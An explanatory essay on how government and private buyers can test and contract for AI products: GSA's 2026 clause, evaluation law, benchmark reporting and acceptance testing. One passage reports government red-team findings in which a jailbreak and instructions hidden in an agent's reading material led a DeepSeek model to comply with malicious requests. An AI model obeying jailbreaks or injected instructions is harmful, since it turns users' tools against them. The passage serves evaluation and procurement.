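GSA's new contract clause gives the buyer more control. It became mandatory for new GSA contracts on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking still to come. The clause applies when the government buys a product that handles government data and has a language model as a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). Zava reports that the government may run its own automated benchmarks on the system as configured for its users. The government may also suspend use at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA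 issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

The clause also sets deadlines for what happens after the sale:

- Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the old and new models at the same time. The minimum is 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
- The contractor has seven days to report a change that materially weakens performance, truthfulness or guardrails. It must describe how it evaluated the change and what harm it found.
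- The contractor has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause.

These terms are weaker than they first appear. "Reasonable efforts" does not guarantee access. If another company controls the model, the contractor only has to pass on the retirement notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. The seven days begin when the contractor identifies the harmful change, not when the change takes effect. The benefits chatbot answers about 9,300 questions a week, so if an update raised its rate of serious errors to 3%, residents could receive about 280 seriously wrong answers between the discovery and the notice.

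The government's tests also cover vague subjects, including bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says in Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026) that she does not know exactly what the last phrase means. A score for it would have the same weakness as scores from the many benchmarks with contested definitions, and a supplier could lose a contract over it.

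Secrecy also involves a trade-off. Under the June draft of the clause, the government could test without warning and did not have to disclose its benchmarks in advance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. That makes it hard for a supplier to tune its product to the test, but the supplier also has to guess what the government wants.

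### The argument that evaluation is already a legal duty

Ho and colleagues begin with a law school that was about to buy an AI product from a start-up. The licence prohibited the school from any "test or review" of the system. Even with experts in AI governance on its staff, the school got the prohibition removed only in last-minute negotiations.

The article argues that a federal agency already has the authority, and largely the duty, to do better. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals, measure results and report on them. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to plan studies of important questions about their programmes. Procurement rules let the government inspect and test what it buys, ask for prototypes first, and require contractors to keep evidence that a product meets the contract. An agency could apply all of these laws to AI, though none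 was written for it.

Agencies have rarely done so, as the article's examples show. The Social Security Administration set a target of 215 days for processing initial disability claims and planned to use automation to reduce its backlog, but its performance plan contains almost nothing about how it would measure the automated tools' accuracy. The Department of Homeland Security reported that a system for identifying suspicious travellers and cargo exceeded its target on every measure. These included uptime and the value of drugs seized, but not false positives. In 2024, the department also listed 26 uses of AI that affect people's rights, but its evaluation plan for 2025 mentioned none of them.

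A randomised trial in Colorado shows what agencies miss without a control group. It tested a generative AI tool that helped staff establish the facts in benefit claims. Reviewers liked the tool, and results improved on historical baselines, but the trial found no time saving compared with the control group. A buyer who relied on staff feedback would have paid for a time saving that the trial did not find. The tool may have made reviewers more consistent with each other, which could be worth paying for.

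Ho and colleagues argue convincingly that agencies may evaluate AI, but less convincingly that the law requires them to do it well. Agencies decide which programmes are "significant" enough to study under the Evidence Act, and the 1993 law lets them choose measures they can easily meet. The OMB memos are more specific about AI, but the next administration can rescind them. Agencies are also short of money. The Treasury has over 100,000 staff but fewer than five full-time evaluators, and the GSA office that had run more than 120 evaluations for other agencies since 2015 no longer exists.

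These laws do not bind private buyers. Ho and colleagues advise private buyers to refuse any contract term that bans testing and to treat test suites and error analyses as part of the purchase. Ho and colleagues also want Congress and OMB to declare such bans unenforceable in government contracts for AI that affects rights or safety.

### Reading a government assessment

A buyer who cannot test every candidate may find that the government has tested one of them. NIST lists 2026 assessments of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. An assessment from September 2025 is useful to practise on because CAISI directly compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks of ability, security and other properties.

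In one test using a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. In another test, CAISI hid malicious instructions in material that an agent had to read. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading American models.

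A company that planned to give an agent access to its email could reasonably have ruled out that DeepSeek model, or asked its supplier what protection the supplier had added. It could also have asked for the finished product to be tested with the same attack. But the assessment could not show how a product with its own filters would behave, and a buyer cannot work out from "12 times as likely" how often the attacks succeed. The assessment was also little help in choosing between two American models, and all the models it covered are now old.

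DualChem, a newer benchmark, tests how models handle chemistry questions that could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale AI released it in October 2026 as the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre, now called CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 leading models on its 600 questions. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Even when a model recognised that a question might have a harmful use, it usually answered.

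An accuracy of 67% may please a chemical company and worry a security official. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much a model helps a novice, but accuracy alone does not measure that. Scale keeps the questions private to prevent contamination, so a buyer has to rely on Scale or the government to run the test.

### Reports that non-specialists can read

Most published scores lack the details a buyer needs to interpret them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so a buyer usually has no second score to compare with the supplier's.

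When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These cases are a small and possibly unusual part of the collection. Some of the missing settings may also be in documents outside the researchers' sources, so the figures reflect what a reader can easily find, which may be less than what testers recorded.

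Earlier proposals for better reporting include model cards, which describe a model, and BenchmarkCards, which describe a test. Reuel and colleagues argue that such formats each cover only part of an evaluation and that forms filled in by hand have not been widely used. Their system fills in most of the record automatically from existing sources.

Readers can trace each headline score in an Evaluation Card to the measurement behind it. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of a test called MATH-500, as presented by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The card also flags missing settings and incomplete documentation, and shows whether the developer or an outsider reported the score and whether different reports disagree. Researchers and policy readers get different views of the same record.

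A buyer could use these flags to list questions for the supplier. Item-level data would let a specialist check more, including which test questions the model failed. But a complete card can still describe a test that is irrelevant to the purchase. The system also covers published results for models, not a chatbot that a supplier has configured for one agency.

### Rewriting "passed safety evaluation, 98.7%"

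The sentence in the brochure could mean that the model refused 98.7% of harmful requests, that a grader rated 98.7% of its ordinary answers as safe, or that ten scores averaged 98.7. Suppose the agency asks and learns that the supplier's staff sent 1,000 harmful requests from a public benchmark to the model alone, and that an automated grader counted 987 refusals.

An accurate version would be "The underlying model refused 987 of 1,000 harmful requests from a public benchmark, according to an automated grader." With this wording, the agency can see that the result has little to do with benefits. Rewording the claim again cannot fix that, so somebody has to run another test.

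Suppose the agency pays for one, with requests that a benefits service might really receive, such as help with forging evidence or questions about a neighbour's claim. The chatbot happens to refuse 987 of 1,000 again. The agency could rely on a claim like this:

> Version 4.2 of the chatbot, with the agency's instructions, its rulebook of 1 November 2026 and all filters switched on, refused 987 of 1,000 improper requests. Benefits staff wrote the requests, and the supplier had not seen them. Two experts marked every reply. With 95% confidence, the failure rate on requests of this kind is below 2.1%, which is within the 2.5% limit the agency set before the test. None of the 13 failures revealed personal data. An independent firm, paid by the agency, ran the test once, in November 2026. This claim expires on 30 June 2027, or as soon as the model, instructions, rulebook or filters change. It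 does not cover repeated attempts to get round a refusal, or whether the chatbot's advice is correct.

The score is still 98.7%, but the agency can now connect it to a risk. If residents make about 40 improper requests a month, a failure rate below 2.1% means fewer than one failure a month on average, as long as the real requests resemble those in the test. The agency also knows what it still has to find out, most importantly whether the advice is correct.

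The expiry date is a matter of judgement. Six or seven months might be too long for a service that attackers target every day, and needlessly short for one that hardly changes. The condition about changes matters more, but taken literally it could end the claim within weeks, because the agency will edit its rulebook whenever a benefit rate changes. The agency and the supplier therefore need to agree which changes require a full retest and which require only a short one.

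### Contract terms and what they cost

Even the rewritten claim describes one version during one month. A buyer can cover some of what it leaves out in the contract.

| Term | What it adds to the score | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Right to test and to share the results | Somebody other than the supplier can check the claim | Some suppliers may charge more or decline to bid |
| Acceptance test on the buyer's own cases | Evidence about the configured product, before the buyer pays in full | Experts' time to write questions and mark answers |
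| Retest on change | Evidence that the claim still holds for the new version | The same work again, and access to two versions at once |
| Incident notice | Information about failures that the test missed | Staff on both sides to investigate and respond |

An expert who needs five minutes per answer would take about 42 hours to mark 500 answers. The agency could manage that once, but repeating it for monthly updates would take about 500 hours a year. The agency could instead ask 100 questions after a minor update. If the chatbot makes no serious errors on them, the agency can rule out a serious error rate of 3% or more with 95% confidence. But a chatbot whose true rate is still 0.6% would make at least one serious error on 100 questions about 45% of the time, so the agency would often have to run the full test anyway.

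The agency should run its acceptance test with secret questions through the website that residents will use. As Zava points out, a demonstration on a separate connection to the model does not show how the actual service behaves.

A requirement to report incidents needs to define "incident". GSA's 72-hour rule covers violations of the clause, but a chatbot could give a family ruinous advice without its supplier violating the clause. The agency might define an incident as any reply that could cost somebody a payment or that reveals personal data. It should also ask the supplier to report faults that other customers find in the same product, since they may find them months before the agency does. For AI agents, GSA's clause requires a summary of the system's recorded steps, which would help an investigator work out what happened.

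Suppliers object to the cost of such terms. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, asked GSA to phase in the June draft and reduce its compliance burdens. After GSA published the final clause, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, told Will that parts of it could still keep technology companies out of the public sector market. If the Alliance is right, a buyer who insists on every term may have fewer, and perhaps worse, products to choose from. GSA made at least one concession, capping a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after termination for cause at 25% of the order.

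A small buyer has less bargaining power than the federal government and may not get all four terms. If it can get only one, the right to test is probably the most valuable, because the buyer can then run acceptance tests and retests at its own expense, even if the supplier never sends a notice.
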